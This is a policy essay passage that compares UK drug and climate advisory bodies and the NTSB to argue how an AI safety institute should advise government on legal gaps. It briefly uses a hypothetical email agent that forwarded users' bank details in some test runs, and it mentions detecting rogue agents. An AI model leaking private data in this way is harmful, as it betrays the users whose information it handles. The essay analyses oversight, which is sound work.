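Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has had a formal role in legislation since 1971. Ministers must consult it before changing which drugs the law controls, but they don't have to follow its advice. In 2008 it advised them to keep cannabis in class C, which carries the lightest penalties, but they moved the drug to class B. In 2009 they rejected its advice to move ecstasy down from class A.

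That October the council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, published a lecture in which he criticised the cannabis decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

Both men had a reasonable case. Nutt was comparing harms, which was his job, and the public had paid for his expertise. But any ranking of drugs has to combine deaths, addiction, crime and family breakdown, and evidence alone can't determine how much each should count. A drug's class also sets prison terms, which is a decision for politicians. Advice that a drug "belongs in class C" combines the evidence with judgments about weighting and punishment. The council's advice would have been easier to defend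 if it had published the separate harms and then shown how different weights changed the ranking.

Under principles the government adopted in 2010, advisers' academic freedom is protected and ministers are expected to explain publicly when they reject scientific advice. Ministers still seem more willing to follow advice when it supports a ban. When the council recommended banning the stimulant mephedrone in March 2010, the ban took effect 18 days later. The council advised against banning khat in 2013 and nitrous oxide in 2023, but ministers banned both. Cannabis was an exception, moving down to class C in 2004 on the council's advice. Under a government that wants AI investment, ministers could have the opposite preference, welcoming reassurance from an AI institute and resisting its warnings.

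Drug advice can take effect quickly because ministers only have to change a list under an existing act. Australia has no such list for AI. The council's members also had other careers, mostly in universities and medicine, and could afford to resign. The Australian institute's staff are public servants, who risk their livelihoods and work under rules that limit public criticism of government policy. A mid-level tester is unlikely to disagree publicly when even an eminent professor couldn't do so and keep the position.

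### Climate advisers with a target

The UK's Climate Change Committee is the adviser with the most influence on legislation. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it recommends carbon budgets, which cap the country's emissions over five-year periods. A government that sets a different cap has to publish its reasons. The committee also reports to parliament on progress every summer, and the government has to respond by 15 October.

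Governments set the first six carbon budgets at the levels the committee recommended. In May 2019 it advised a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, and the target became law eight weeks later. But that same summer the committee reported that the government had fully carried out only one of the 25 main policy actions from its previous progress report. Ministers in 2019 could legislate for 2050 without giving up much themselves, whereas insulating homes and changing farming would have meant spending money and losing votes straight away. Governments could treat AI advice the same way, by passing a general duty to manage serious risks and then leaving the regulator short of engineers.

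The committee can recommend freely because parliament has already settled the main question of values. The goal is to cut emissions, and progress can be measured in tonnes. Parliaments haven't agreed on an equivalent goal for AI safety, and it's hard to see what unit would measure progress towards one. An institute could use the committee's approach for narrower problems. If parliament required companies to detect a rogue agent within 24 hours, the institute could measure how close they were to meeting that target and recommend ways to meet it.

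A statute doesn't put an adviser beyond politics either. In October 2025 the Conservatives, who had supported the 2008 act, promised to repeal it.

### Terms for giving advice

Publishing the advice is the easiest safeguard. It lets other experts find mistakes, makes it riskier for companies or ministers to pressure the institute quietly, and gives parliament something to ask about. Some findings would help attackers, so the institute should be able to publish the legal point and keep the technical details in a confidential annex. For example, a statement that current law doesn't require developers to monitor agents during training would not help an attacker.

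A duty to respond is worth having, as long as nobody expects too much from it. The American secretary's 90 days would be a sensible deadline. Australia's government has a poor record without a firm deadline. It took 16 months to answer the Senate's 2024 report on AI, although governments are supposed to answer Senate committees within three. The duty should fall on the minister responsible for the law in question, because a reply from the industry minister is of little use if the institute finds a gap in privacy law. It should also cover only advice about gaps, options and recommendations, because a department that had to answer every test result would soon start sending standard replies.

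Follow-up after the reply probably matters more. The NTSB keeps each recommendation open until the recipient has acted or the board gives up, and it labels the outcome. An institute could keep a similar public list of legal gaps. If a minister replied once and then forgot about a gap, senators would still see an entry marked "open since March 2027" and could raise it at hearings.

The institute should also separate findings from recommendations on the page. The NTSB's report on the Washington collision has 75 findings and 50 recommendations. For the email agent, the institute could write the advice in four parts:

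1. The agent forwarded bank details in 12 of 100 runs, and only the developer can fix the cause.
2. The institute's lawyers could find no duty on the developer in the Privacy Act, and the privacy regulator agrees.
3. Parliament could extend the duty to developers, require a test before sale, or rely on guidance. The institute expects the test to catch about 60% of leaks and has no estimate of its cost.
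4. The institute makes no recommendation, because the choice depends on how much cost small developers should bear.

A minister who disagrees with the third part can still use the first. When the institute recommends something, it should state the goal it is assuming, so that people who reject that goal know they can ignore the advice.

The institute needs lawyers to write the second part. Three might cost about $600,000 a year with overheads, or 8% of its average budget, which is a lot for a body already short of testers. Borrowing them from the Attorney-General's Department would cost less, and they would know whom to contact, but they may be reluctant to tell their own department that a law it administers is out of date.

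Regulators should see the advice before ministers do. They know about court cases and enforcement problems that testers may not, and they can stop the institute from announcing a legal gap that doesn't exist. But consultation could become a veto, or several agencies could each remove the sentence they dislike. Limiting consultation to 15 working days would help, as would publishing the regulators' comments next to the advice. If the privacy regulator thinks the institute is wrong about developers, parliament should be able to read both views.
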